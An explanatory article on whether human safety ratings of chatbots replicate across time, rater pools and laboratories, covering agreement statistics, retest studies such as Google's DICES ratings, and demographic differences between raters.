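# Do human safety evaluations of chatbots replicate across time and laboratories?

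## What is a human safety evaluation, and what would it mean for one to replicate?

A human safety evaluation is a study in which people judge how a chatbot behaves. A chatbot uses a large language model to compose a new answer to every message, so nobody can inspect all of its answers beforehand. Developers, researchers and regulators instead collect a sample of conversations or single answers, called *items*, and ask people, called *raters*, to judge them. They then combine the judgments into one number for the whole chatbot, its *system score*. A typical system score is the share of answers that raters called unsafe.

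Companies and officials use such numbers to decide, for example, whether a model is fit for release. They are assuming that the number describes the chatbot and would have been much the same with other raters in another month. *Replication* tests this assumption by repeating the evaluation with new raters, in a new laboratory or at a later date, and comparing the results.

### Labels, votes and attacks

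In the simplest kind of evaluation, raters label each response safe or unsafe. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a study of methods for grading chatbot safety, three experts saw the user's prompt, the surrounding conversation, the chatbot's response and a written definition of the relevant type of harm. A response counted as safe if it refused the harmful request, steered the user towards something harmless, or gave only general, lawful information that the definition allowed. Each expert labelled every response independently, and the majority label became the "gold standard", the label treated as correct.

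In voting, by contrast, the voter compares two answers and never has to say whether either is acceptable. The best-known example is the website Arena, formerly LMArena. As Arena's *How It Works* explains, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning which models wrote them. Arena uses the votes to produce a *leaderboard*, a public ranking of chatbots. Voters choose the answer that best fits their needs, which may not be the safer one. To rank chatbots by safety, an evaluator can keep the same format, supply prompts that invite harmful answers, and ask voters which chatbot handled them better.

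In *red teaming*, people deliberately try to make the chatbot behave unsafely, and someone judges whether they succeeded. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) piloted a harmless version in which testers tried to make a chatbot reveal plot spoilers for television series, which stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Annotators then read the dialogues and recorded whether the chatbot had broken its rules, either by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content. The testers also reported in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that count as successful, can therefore come from either the annotators or the testers, who may judge the same session differently.

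### What a repeat can change

A laboratory that repeats one of these studies must change at least the date. If it shows the same raters the same items some weeks later, it measures *test-retest reliability*, which is how far people agree with their own earlier answers. If it uses new raters, it compares answers between people, as any study that collects several ratings per item already does. *Inter-rater reliability* is agreement between the different raters of one study, beyond what chance would produce.

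New individuals may still come from the same *rater pool*, the population from which a study recruits, such as one crowdwork platform in one country. Changing the pool is a bigger change. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety in language models, used both parents and a clinical specialist to judge whether a response was suitable for an adolescent, and two such groups can't be assumed to agree. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, define a replication as a second rating of the same items with a slight change in the set-up, such as a different pool or different guidelines. Their *cross-replication reliability* is the agreement between raters from two separate runs.

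A new laboratory usually changes several things at once. It writes its own instructions or trains its raters for longer, and it may use a different rule for discarding careless work. Even with identical written guidelines, two teams can answer raters' questions differently.

The items can change too. LMArena describes its tests as using "constantly changing prompts and a rotating user base", and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue entry for a set of Arena votes, notes that prompts almost never recur from one pair of models to another. Researchers therefore cannot check such a leaderboard by asking whether a second voter agreed with the first on the same pair of answers, but they can compare the rankings from successive batches of votes.

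Last, the chatbot's answers can change. Developers update models, sometimes without changing their names, and even the same model may word its answer differently the second time because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. A labelling study can avoid this problem by showing every group of raters the same saved answers, but a red-team study of a live chatbot can't, because each attempt produces a new conversation.

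If a laboratory repeats an evaluation with only the rater pool changed and gets a different result, the new pool is the likely cause, once sampling error is ruled out. If the items and the chatbot have changed too, any of the three changes could explain the difference. Getting the same result after all three changes is stronger evidence that the finding holds generally than getting it after one, though the effects of the changes could also have cancelled out.

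### Four levels at which a result can hold or fail

"The same result" can also mean the same label from one rater on one item, the same combined verdict on that item, the same system score, or the same ranking of several systems. A result can replicate at one of these levels but not at another.

If 60% of a rater pool would call an answer unsafe, the combined verdict of three raters drawn at random from the pool, decided by majority, will be "unsafe" about 65% of the time. Two such panels working independently will reach the same verdict only about 54% of the time, little better than chance, even though only the raters differ. If 95% of the pool would call the answer unsafe, two panels will agree about 99% of the time. How well combined verdicts replicate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline items the evaluation contains.

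The overall safety score can stay the same even when verdicts on individual answers change. If a second panel changes as many borderline answers from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe, the share rated unsafe is unchanged. That may be enough for a user who wants to know which of two chatbots is safer, but it is not enough for a developer who wants to remove particular bad answers from a training set, because the two panels would flag different answers.

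Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. Suppose one pool of raters finds 4% of chatbot A's answers and 8% of chatbot B's unsafe, while a stricter pool finds 9% and 15%. Both pools rate A as safer, but a regulator with a limit of 5% would pass A on the first pool's ratings and fail it on the second's. The ranking can also change when scores barely move, if two chatbots are nearly level. Scores of 5.1% and 5.3% can become 5.3% and 5.2% in a repeat, which reverses the ranking even though neither score changes by more than 0.2 percentage points.

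So a claim that an evaluation "replicates" is incomplete unless it says at which level, and the level that matters depends on how the evaluation is used. Removing bad answers requires sound verdicts on individual items, applying a legal threshold requires a stable score, and choosing between products requires only a stable ranking.

### How researchers measure agreement

The obvious measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It has a serious weakness in safety work, where most answers are usually harmless. Two raters who call nearly everything safe will agree on nearly everything, whether or not they recognise the same dangers.

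Cohen's kappa, a coefficient from 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the raters reached, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each of them uses each label, and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters read the same 100 conversations and each calls 10 of them unsafe, but only 2 of those are the same.

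| | Second rater: unsafe | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: unsafe** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **First rater: safe** | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The raters agree on 2 + 82 = 84 conversations, or 84%. If each had assigned 10 unsafe labels at random, both would say "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of conversations and "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Of the 18 conversations that at least one rater flagged as unsafe, both flagged only 2. Although the raters agree barely more often than they would by chance, each working alone would have reported the same system score of 10% unsafe.

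The same 84% agreement can produce a much higher kappa. If each rater had called 50 conversations unsafe and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa depends on how common unsafe answers are in the sample as well as on the raters' skill, and critics have long complained that it can seem too low when one label is rare. To interpret kappa, a reader needs the table, or at least the share of unsafe labels.

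On a widely used scale from 1977, kappa values up to 0.20 count as "slight" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", and journals have often expected about 0.6. Wong and colleagues consider such fixed thresholds unreasonable for subjective questions put to crowdworkers with different cultures and training. They would instead compare a study's kappa with the kappa from a replication on the same items, which seems fairer but is possible only when a replication exists.

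*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two raters above, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits crowdwork, where each person usually sees only some of the items. It also handles graded scales. If raters score harm from 1 to 4, alpha can count a 1 against a 4 as a worse disagreement than a 3 against a 4.

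The intraclass correlation (ICC), a common statistic for numerical ratings, measures how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between items and how much comes from the raters. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2022) defines it as the variance between items divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Averaging K ratings per item reduces the error by dividing the rater-related part of the variance by K.

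Suppose that real differences between items contribute a variance of 1 to the ratings and the raters contribute 4. One rating then has an ICC of 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20, and the average of 16 ratings has an ICC of 1 / (1 + 4/16), or 0.80. The individual ratings have poor reliability but their average has good reliability, so a paper that reports "the ICC" without saying which could give either impression. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the coefficient and ask researchers to name the one they used. Among these forms, an ICC for "agreement" penalises a rater who scores everything a point higher than a colleague does, while an ICC for "consistency" ignores the gap because both raters still put the items in the same order.

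All these coefficients describe ratings of items. To compare a whole system's scores across repeated studies, researchers can use the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average.

A low coefficient does not show why raters disagreed. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates several causes: a rater may ignore or misapply the instructions, the instructions may not settle the case, the item may contain too little information, or the answer may depend on the rater's own values. These causes should have different effects when the ratings are repeated. A mistake made from tiredness should often disappear when the same person rates the item again, whereas a difference in values should persist, so the same raters would keep disagreeing. This is a good reason to measure test-retest and inter-rater reliability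 together.

### Raters can agree and be wrong

A measurement can be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, without being valid, meaning correct. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as evidence of validity, because raters can misread a concept in the same way or share the same mistaken assumption. For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine in a calm, careful tone, raters without medical training might all label the answer safe, both today and in six months. Kappa could be perfect even though the verdict was wrong. Adding raters from the same pool would not help, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everybody makes. Another laboratory that used the same instructions and recruited similar people could reproduce the mistake.

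Validity depends more on reliability than reliability does on validity. A nearly random label cannot accurately record whether an item is safe, so ten Hove and colleagues treat inter-rater reliability as a limit on the validity of ratings. This limit needs careful interpretation in safety work, because some items may have no single correct label. Two parents can both understand a response and still disagree about whether a fourteen-year-old should read it. A laboratory could raise its agreement figures by recruiting only parents who think alike, but it would then be measuring a narrower group's opinion, though more repeatably.

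## Does a safety rating hold when it is repeated months later?

Researchers at Google came closest to testing this directly when they asked people to rate the same 990 chatbot conversations in two rounds, four months apart. Some people who took part in both rounds changed a great many answers. The published figures do not show what share of their answers they changed, or whether the chatbot's score would have been different.

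### The four-month repeat

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, drew the 990 conversations from a collection of about 8,000. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in a later analysis of the same data, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, explain that the people talking to the chatbot had instructions to provoke it into an unsafe answer. Raters read each conversation and judged the chatbot's final response "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" on 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. A 25th question asked whether the whole conversation made sense. Each round used 96 raters in India and the United States. Forty of them rated each conversation, compared with between one and five in most studies, so each round produced about 990,000 answers.

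Nineteen raters took part in both rounds. Aroyo and colleagues counted how often each of them answered the same question about the same conversation differently the second time. Eleven of the nineteen did so at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Changes in the chatbot cannot explain these differences, because both rounds used the same saved conversations.

How serious these contradictions are depends on how many answers each person repeated, which the paper does not report. Homan and colleagues list 33,116 rater-conversation pairs in the second round, or about 345 conversations per rater. Each conversation has 25 answers, so a returning rater who saw 100 of the same conversations in both rounds would have repeated 2,500 answers. Ten contradictions would then be 0.4% of the repeated answers, which is excellent. The rater with 3,199 contradictions must have repeated at least 128 conversations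 and cannot have repeated more than 990. That rater therefore changed at least 13% of the repeated answers, and possibly far more.

How often individual answers change is also a poor guide to how often the overall judgment of a conversation changes. Homan and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that rater answers "unsafe" to any safety question. A rater who objects only to harmful content in the first round and only to unfair bias in the second has changed two answers, but the overall judgment is "unsafe" both times. The same rule can also make the overall judgment less stable than the individual answers. If a rater ticks "unsafe" by mistake on 1% of questions, and the mistakes are independent, about 21% of harmless conversations will be judged unsafe when there are 24 questions. Most of those conversations would not be judged unsafe again in the next round.

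Aroyo and colleagues take their main results from the second round alone and compare the two rounds only for the returning raters. They do not report whether the majority verdicts or the share of unsafe conversations stayed the same between rounds. Some verdicts would almost certainly have changed with smaller panels. The raters split nearly evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Two panels of three raters, drawn from a pool this divided, would reach different majority verdicts on 43% to 50% of these conversations, or around 12% of the full set, even if no rater changed their mind.

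Two later papers use the data for other purposes. Homan and colleagues pool both rounds with a third, in which raters judged 350 new conversations, to study how people's backgrounds affect their ratings. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which accompanied the public release of the data, focuses on the 350 new conversations. Homan and colleagues report that 13 raters returned, rather than 19, but the release contains 173 different raters for the 990 conversations, which is the exact total for two groups of 96 with 19 people in common.

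Readers can probably calculate the missing figures from a public file. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software library, describes the file as having 72,103 rows for the 990 conversations. Each row records the rater, the conversation, the time period and the rater's answers. An analyst could find the raters who appear in both periods, match their conversations and calculate their kappa, then compare majority verdicts and the share of unsafe conversations between periods.

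A change in scores between the two rounds could come from the mix of raters rather than the passing of four months, because the mix of American and Indian raters varied from one conversation to another in the first round and the researchers evened it out in the second. Careless raters could also distort the comparison. Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters from the combined data for disagreeing with everyone else unusually often, repeating the same answer, or working suspiciously fast or slowly. If the rater with 3,199 contradictions was among them, that number is evidence of poor work, not of how much a conscientious person's view of safety changes in four months.

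### Retests are rare, and most are small

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the main archive of language-processing research, which held more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that measured whether raters agreed with themselves. Many of the 80,000 involve no human ratings, so the share among relevant papers must be higher than these figures suggest. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation, and only one concerned abusive language. Most collected the repeat ratings in the same session as the originals, and 15 did not give enough information to work out the interval.

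People who run rating projects don't seem to retest much either. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers with experience of such projects in late 2025, and very few had measured test-retest reliability. One said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, in which crowdworkers in the United States labeled 50 items from each of four language tasks and labeled the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds. They repeated their own label 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% of the time on the task nearest to chatbot safety, deciding whether a post was offensive. Someone answering a yes-or-no question at random would match their earlier answer half the time, so 74% is about halfway from chance to perfect consistency. The researchers had deliberately chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed,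 so consistency would probably have been higher on an ordinary sample.

On the offensive-language items in this study, two different raters disagreed 31.7% of the time, while one rater disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time. A single person's inconsistency is about four fifths as large as the disagreement between people. Lasting differences between people could therefore account for as little as about a fifth of the disagreement on these items, even though researchers often take disagreement about offensive content as a sign that people hold different values.

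Preferences between two answers are no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored personal information, ten participants returned after three days and chose again between the same pairs of saved answers, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Choices first marked as "much better" held in 74% of 46 comparisons, and those marked "slightly better" held in 59% of 29. With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be luck, though it makes sense that strong preferences would last longer. Despite this uncertainty, the researchers kept only the strong preferences when they tested their model.

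*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) covers a topic closer to safety. Its 25 raters looked for 20 manipulation techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues in which someone tried to influence an adolescent. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Agreement between a rater's first and second labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.44. It was 0.51 among the psychologists and communication experts and 0.39 among the parents, teachers and adolescents. Agreement between different raters was lower, at 0.32 in the first round.

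The raters in that study applied 1,821 technique labels in the first round and 1,816 in the second, but on average they kept only 65% of the original labels. The totals were close because the raters added almost as many labels as they dropped. Changes in individual ratings can cancel out in a system score in the same way.

The study with the longest gap between repeated ratings is also the least related to chatbots. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) examined how one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the expert's repeated attempts was much higher for the segment boundaries (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) than for the labels (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had invented the labelling scheme and was unlikely to have misunderstood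 it. One reader of ancient myths may not be representative of a safety team. But if safety raters behave similarly, they will reliably notice that something in an answer is wrong but label the type of harm inconsistently. An overall "unsafe" verdict should then hold up better over time than a breakdown by type of harm.

In the ReproHum programme, laboratories repeat one another's language evaluations. Participants in its study 0927-03 also answered the same questions twice, but the questions were about how fluent a text was, not whether it was safe.

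### Why a rater's answer changes

A rater may change an answer because of a slip, a better understanding of the task or a real change of opinion. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate these causes by measuring both how often raters agreed with themselves and how often they agreed with each other. Disagreement between raters who repeated their own answers would suggest differences of opinion, but if the raters also contradicted themselves, the item was probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work was poor. In the first test of this idea, experts marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their marks did not predict the pattern of agreement, and the experts barely agreed on the marks. Separating the causes requires more detailed evidence, starting with the direction of the changes and who made them.

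If raters change their answers because they aren't paying attention, the changes should go in no particular direction and should appear even on easy items. Working very fast is another sign of inattention. In the set of 350 conversations, the typical rater took about 120 seconds per conversation, and Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues checked how often each rater finished in less than a half, a third or a quarter of that time. Checking only whether raters agree with their own earlier ratings can miss the least attentive ones, because a rater who labels everything "safe" without reading it will be perfectly consistent.

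Learning can shift ratings in a consistent direction. In the second round of the manipulation study, raters used the vague label "liking" 25% less than in the first and the more specific "labelling" 46% more. They also worked faster and felt more certain. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret these changes as growing competence. Language models learned the task slightly better from the second round of labels, which gives that interpretation a little independent support. However, the team held a question-and-answer session after the first round, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

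That session shows how easily guidelines can change without anyone rewriting them. When a laboratory revises its instructions, the resulting changes in ratings should start on a known date and appear mostly in the categories it revised. Google's researchers used 24 safety questions for their 990 conversations and 16 for the later 350. A rater who applied the same standard to both sets could still produce different scores under the "any unsafe answer" rule, because fewer questions give fewer chances to answer "unsafe".

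Shifting social norms would also move many raters in the same direction, but over a longer time and without any change to the instructions. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements might have such an effect. To tell a shift in norms from learning, a laboratory can add new raters to the second round. They have not practiced the task, so if they are also stricter than the original raters were in the first round, practice is not the explanation. The new raters must come from the same pool as the original ones, or a difference between pools could be mistaken for a change in norms.

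Even one new rater can lower agreement in a small team. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters reached 62% exact agreement in one round on whether a text showed stigma. In the next round, which included a newcomer, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, while the two returning raters found it in 30% and 25%. Someone who compared only the two agreement figures might have thought that the task had become harder or the raters less careful.

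Memory makes ratings look more stable than they are, because a person who remembers calling an answer unsafe can repeat the label without judging the answer again. Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies that varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from one week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew. Fading memory could explain this, but so could real changes of mind, which have more time to happen over a longer gap. Harvey and colleagues note that there is still no agreed interval for a retest. A few days seems too short for a small set of striking conversations, while over several months learning and changing norms may also affect the ratings. A sensible compromise would be to retest different people after different intervals and report the results for each interval separately.

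### Raters who hand the work to AI

A crowdworker can now paste a conversation into a chatbot and copy its rating. Few raters in the four-month repeat can have done this, because the study was published in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. A laboratory that repeated the study today could not assume the same of its raters.

There are few good measurements of how often crowdworkers use AI to do their tasks. Shvets cites a 2023 study which estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers had used a language model for a writing task. That estimate is old, and it concerns work far more tedious than clicking "safe" or "unsafe", so it can't be assumed to apply to safety ratings. More recent evidence is anecdotal. Two of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 described difficulty preventing crowdworkers from using AI when they weren't supposed to. Harvey and colleagues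 treat this as a separate kind of fault in the data. The label may be reasonable, but it comes from the wrong source if the purpose was to learn what people think.

A retest might not catch raters who rely on a chatbot, and could even favor them. Shvets gave the same segmenting task to three families of language models, ten times each, and their labels agreed from run to run with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85, well above the human expert's 0.17 to 0.29. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models repeated the task almost immediately and the expert waited weeks or months. Still, a rater who used the same chatbot in both rounds could easily look more reliable than one who read the conversations. Several raters using the same chatbot would also agree with one another, and their ratings might all change together when its developer updated it. Fully automated accounts would cause the same problems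 on a larger scale.

Shvets proposes treating unusually stable labels as a warning sign that a machine produced them. The expert's boundaries were much more stable than the expert's labels in all three myths, whereas no model showed a large gap in every myth. But the comparison included only one human, so the test is not yet good enough to use as evidence against a rater. A careful rater with firm opinions might produce labels as stable as a machine's, and a laboratory that rejected people for being too consistent would discard some of its best work.

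### When the chatbot changes as well

If a laboratory collects fresh answers for the second round, the system score can change even if every rater is perfectly consistent, most obviously because the developer has updated the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of sensitive questions it answered directly had dropped from 21% to 5%. Those versions are now of historical interest only, but a laboratory still needs to record the exact version and date, as Shvets did for every run. Even with that record, developers withdraw old models, and outsiders then cannot collect fresh answers to check an earlier result.

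A rating can also change because a chatbot's answers vary randomly. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving an unsafe answer to each of 200 prompts, and a rater who makes no mistakes judges one answer per prompt. The expected score is 5%, but about 95% of runs will score between 2% and 8%. Two laboratories could therefore report 3% and 7% for the same model on the same day without either making an error. Collecting several answers to each prompt narrows this range, but having more raters judge the same 200 answers does not, because it reduces only the uncertainty about how to label those answers.

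### Re-rating stored answers

A laboratory can separate changes in the raters from changes in the chatbot if it keeps the old answers. In the second round it mixes them with new answers to the same prompts, hides which are which, and asks the raters to judge both. Suppose a laboratory does this in January and July and obtains the following shares of unsafe answers:

| | January's answers | July's answers |
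|---|---|---|
| **Rated in January** | 6% | – |
| **Rated in July** | 9% | 5% |

Without the stored answers, the laboratory would see a fall from 6% to 5% and conclude that the chatbot had barely changed. But July's raters found 9% of January's answers unsafe, so the raters had become stricter by 3 percentage points. By that stricter standard the chatbot improved from 9% to 5%. The two changes add up to the one that the laboratory would have observed:

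5% − 6% = (9% − 6%) + (5% − 9%) = 3 − 4 = −1 percentage point

Each figure in the table has its own sampling error, so it would take a large set of answers to be confident that differences this small are real.

In July, the laboratory can bring back some of January's raters and recruit the rest from the same pool. If only the returning raters have become stricter, they probably learned something from the first round. If the newcomers are equally strict, the cause is more likely a change in the guidelines, in social norms or in the kind of people the pool attracts. Returning raters may remember some of January's answers, so the laboratory should analyse their ratings separately.

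To do any of this, the laboratory must store the earlier conversation as well as the final answer, and show it to raters in the same way as in the first round. A reply such as "Yes, that should work" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what came before it. Raters may also recognise an older chatbot by its style or its references to past events, and may then judge it differently. The calculation further assumes that July's raters are equally stricter about old and new answers. If they have become harsher only about medical advice, for example, and the new model gives less of it, part of the apparent improvement depends on which standard the laboratory chose to apply.

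Google's 990 conversations are still available, so a laboratory could show them to new raters without access to the original model. This would show whether people still judge those answers as they did in the first two rounds, but not how safe a current chatbot is.

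## Do different groups of raters reach the same verdict?

Raters from different groups disagree about the safety of many individual chatbot answers, but so do raters from the same group. A rater's country, age, gender and ethnicity account for only a small part of the disagreement. That part still matters because, unlike individual quirks, it does not average out.

### Two countries and two platforms

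The Google study that repeated its ratings after four months also compared groups within a round. Its second round had 72 raters from one recruitment platform and 24 from another, with people in both India and the United States on each platform. To compare two raters' answers about a conversation, Aroyo and colleagues wrote each person's answers to the 24 safety questions as a row of 72 ones and zeros, with three positions per question for "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". The *Hamming distance* between two raters is the share of positions at which their rows differ. Raters who disagree on only one question differ at two of the 72 positions, a distance of about 0.028.

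The average distances between members of the same group were as follows.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Both platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| **India** | 0.045 | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| **Both countries** | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.047 |

Two American raters therefore gave different answers to about 1.1 of the 24 questions on a typical conversation, and two Indian raters to about 2.3. Two Indian raters also disagreed more than two people drawn from the whole study did. Much of the disagreement was among the Indian raters, so the near-even votes on a quarter of the 990 conversations can hardly come from Indians voting one way and Americans the other.

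The gap between platforms is as large as the gap between countries, and it appears within each country, so a different mix of nationalities cannot explain it. The paper's abstract calls the differences between platforms significant, but its results section says they are not statistically significant. It is safer to rely on the results section, because the smaller platform supplied only 12 raters in each country, and a few erratic people could have produced the gap. At most ten of that platform's raters were Indian men, whose average distance from one another, 0.123, was the highest in the study. A sample this small also can't show that the two platforms are interchangeable.

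These distances measure how much the members of a group agree with each other, not whether two groups reach different verdicts. American raters might be close together only because they answered "safe" to nearly everything. Aroyo and colleagues also compared raters across groups and found that women's ratings were close to other women's and significantly further from men's. But the men disagreed widely among themselves, so a woman's ratings would be far from a randomly chosen man's even if the two sexes gave the same answers on average. A fair comparison has to account for the disagreement within each group.

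### Agreement between two runs, step by step

Cross-replication reliability, which Wong and colleagues devised, makes this allowance. Suppose two laboratories rate the same 100 conversations with different rater pools, and each collects three ratings per conversation. The calculation pairs every rating from one laboratory with every rating of the same conversation from the other, which gives nine pairs per conversation and 900 in all. The *observed disagreement* is the share of pairs in which the labels differ. If they differ in 246 pairs, the observed disagreement is 27.3%.

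The *expected disagreement* is the share that would differ if the labels had nothing to do with the conversations. To find it, the analyst pairs each rating in one run with every rating in the other, whichever conversation it belongs to. If 20% of the labels in one run and 30% in the other are "unsafe", the labels differ in 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 38% of these pairs. The formula then has the same form as kappa:

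cross-replication reliability = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement = 1 − 0.273 / 0.38 = 0.28

When each run has one rating per item, this is Cohen's kappa. For numerical scores, the analyst uses the squared difference between two ratings instead of counting mismatched labels.

By the usual standards 0.28 is poor. But suppose that inter-rater reliability was 0.30 within one run and 0.40 within the other. Raters then agreed with strangers from the other laboratory almost as well as with colleagues in their own. Even a perfect repeat of a study with a reliability of 0.30 would have a cross-replication reliability of only 0.30. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, a correction that they adapted from the psychologist Charles Spearman's work of 1904:

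normalised value = 0.28 / √(0.30 × 0.40) = 0.28 / 0.346 = 0.81

A normalised value of 1 means that raters from different runs disagree no more than raters within the same run. The value approximates the correlation between the two runs' average ratings of each item, after correcting for disagreement among individual raters. So in this example, individual raters agree poorly, but the two runs nearly agree on which conversations are worse.

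The two pools of raters disagreed on how many conversations were unsafe. One labelled 20% unsafe and the other 30%, so the system's score rose by half between the two runs, which had a normalised value of 0.81. A laboratory that reports the normalised value should print both scores beside it.

The value is also unstable when raters barely agree, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance errors. Wong and colleagues left confidence intervals to later research.

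### Three cities judging the same faces

Wong and colleagues tried their method on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur chose from 31 labels, nearly all of them emotions. The videos, platform and task layout were the same in every city, so the researchers attribute differences between the cities to the rater pools.

| Label | Cities compared | Reliability within each | Between cities | Normalised |
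|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.05, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

People in Mexico City and Budapest recognised sadness in much the same faces. For awe, agreement between the cities was low mostly because agreement within each city was low, and the normalised value suggests that the two pools were fairly similar. That value deserves little weight, however, because with reliabilities of 0.12, a change of only 0.03 in the agreement between cities would move it by about 0.25.

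Contentment should worry a safety team. Raters within each of the two cities agreed respectably with one another, but the two pools did not agree on which faces looked contented. A laboratory using only one pool would have seen no reason for concern. Mexico City and Budapest matched well on this label, with a normalised value of 0.85, so Kuala Lumpur was the exception. Raters in Kuala Lumpur also agreed far more about contemplation than raters elsewhere did. High agreement within a pool can arise because its members are very similar, as Wong and colleagues point out, and then it may not extend to other people.

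Faces are very different from chatbot answers, and most evaluations have a written definition of "unsafe", which should help different groups of raters apply it consistently. Groups could still apply it differently if the definition contains words such as "offensive" or "inappropriate" that people interpret differently in each country.

### Age, gender and ethnicity within one country

To compare groups within a single country, Google's researchers had 123 people in the United States each judge all 350 of the later conversations, so no group could look stricter just because it had seen worse ones. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnicities. They removed 19 people for poor work, which left 104 raters. The public dataset DICES contains these ratings and those of the 990 conversations.

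In one of these conversations, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Of the Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. A panel of only Black raters would probably have reached the opposite verdict from a panel of only White raters. But a researcher can find a striking example in almost any set of 350 conversations, so establishing a general pattern requires other kinds of evidence.

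Homan and colleagues looked for differences between demographic groups by fitting *multilevel models* to all 1,340 conversations. Such a model predicts each rating by adding up several terms. One is for the conversation, since some are worse than others, one is for the individual rater, since some people are stricter, and others are for demographic groups. Without the term for the individual, hundreds of ratings by one very strict woman would count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about women.

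Gender alone had no clear effect, but it mattered in combination with ethnicity. East Asian women reported fewer risks than East Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups. The researchers say that ethnicity alone had no clear effect either, but they base this on a model with terms combining gender and ethnicity, in which the coefficient for each ethnicity describes only the men. In their simpler model, South Asian raters had about three times the odds of White raters of giving a more severe rating (95% interval 2.2 to 4.4), and East Asian raters had about half the odds of White raters.

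The paper's account of age is inconsistent. One passage says that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but the coefficient, the chart and the discussion all show that younger raters found more answers unsafe. The second version is almost certainly correct. But the oldest group was stricter than the youngest on the lynching conversation, at 67% against 55%, so the general pattern does not predict how the groups will rate a particular answer.

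The raters lived in two countries, but none of these models includes the rater's country. Most of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, so their apparent strictness may be due more to where they lived than to their ethnicity.

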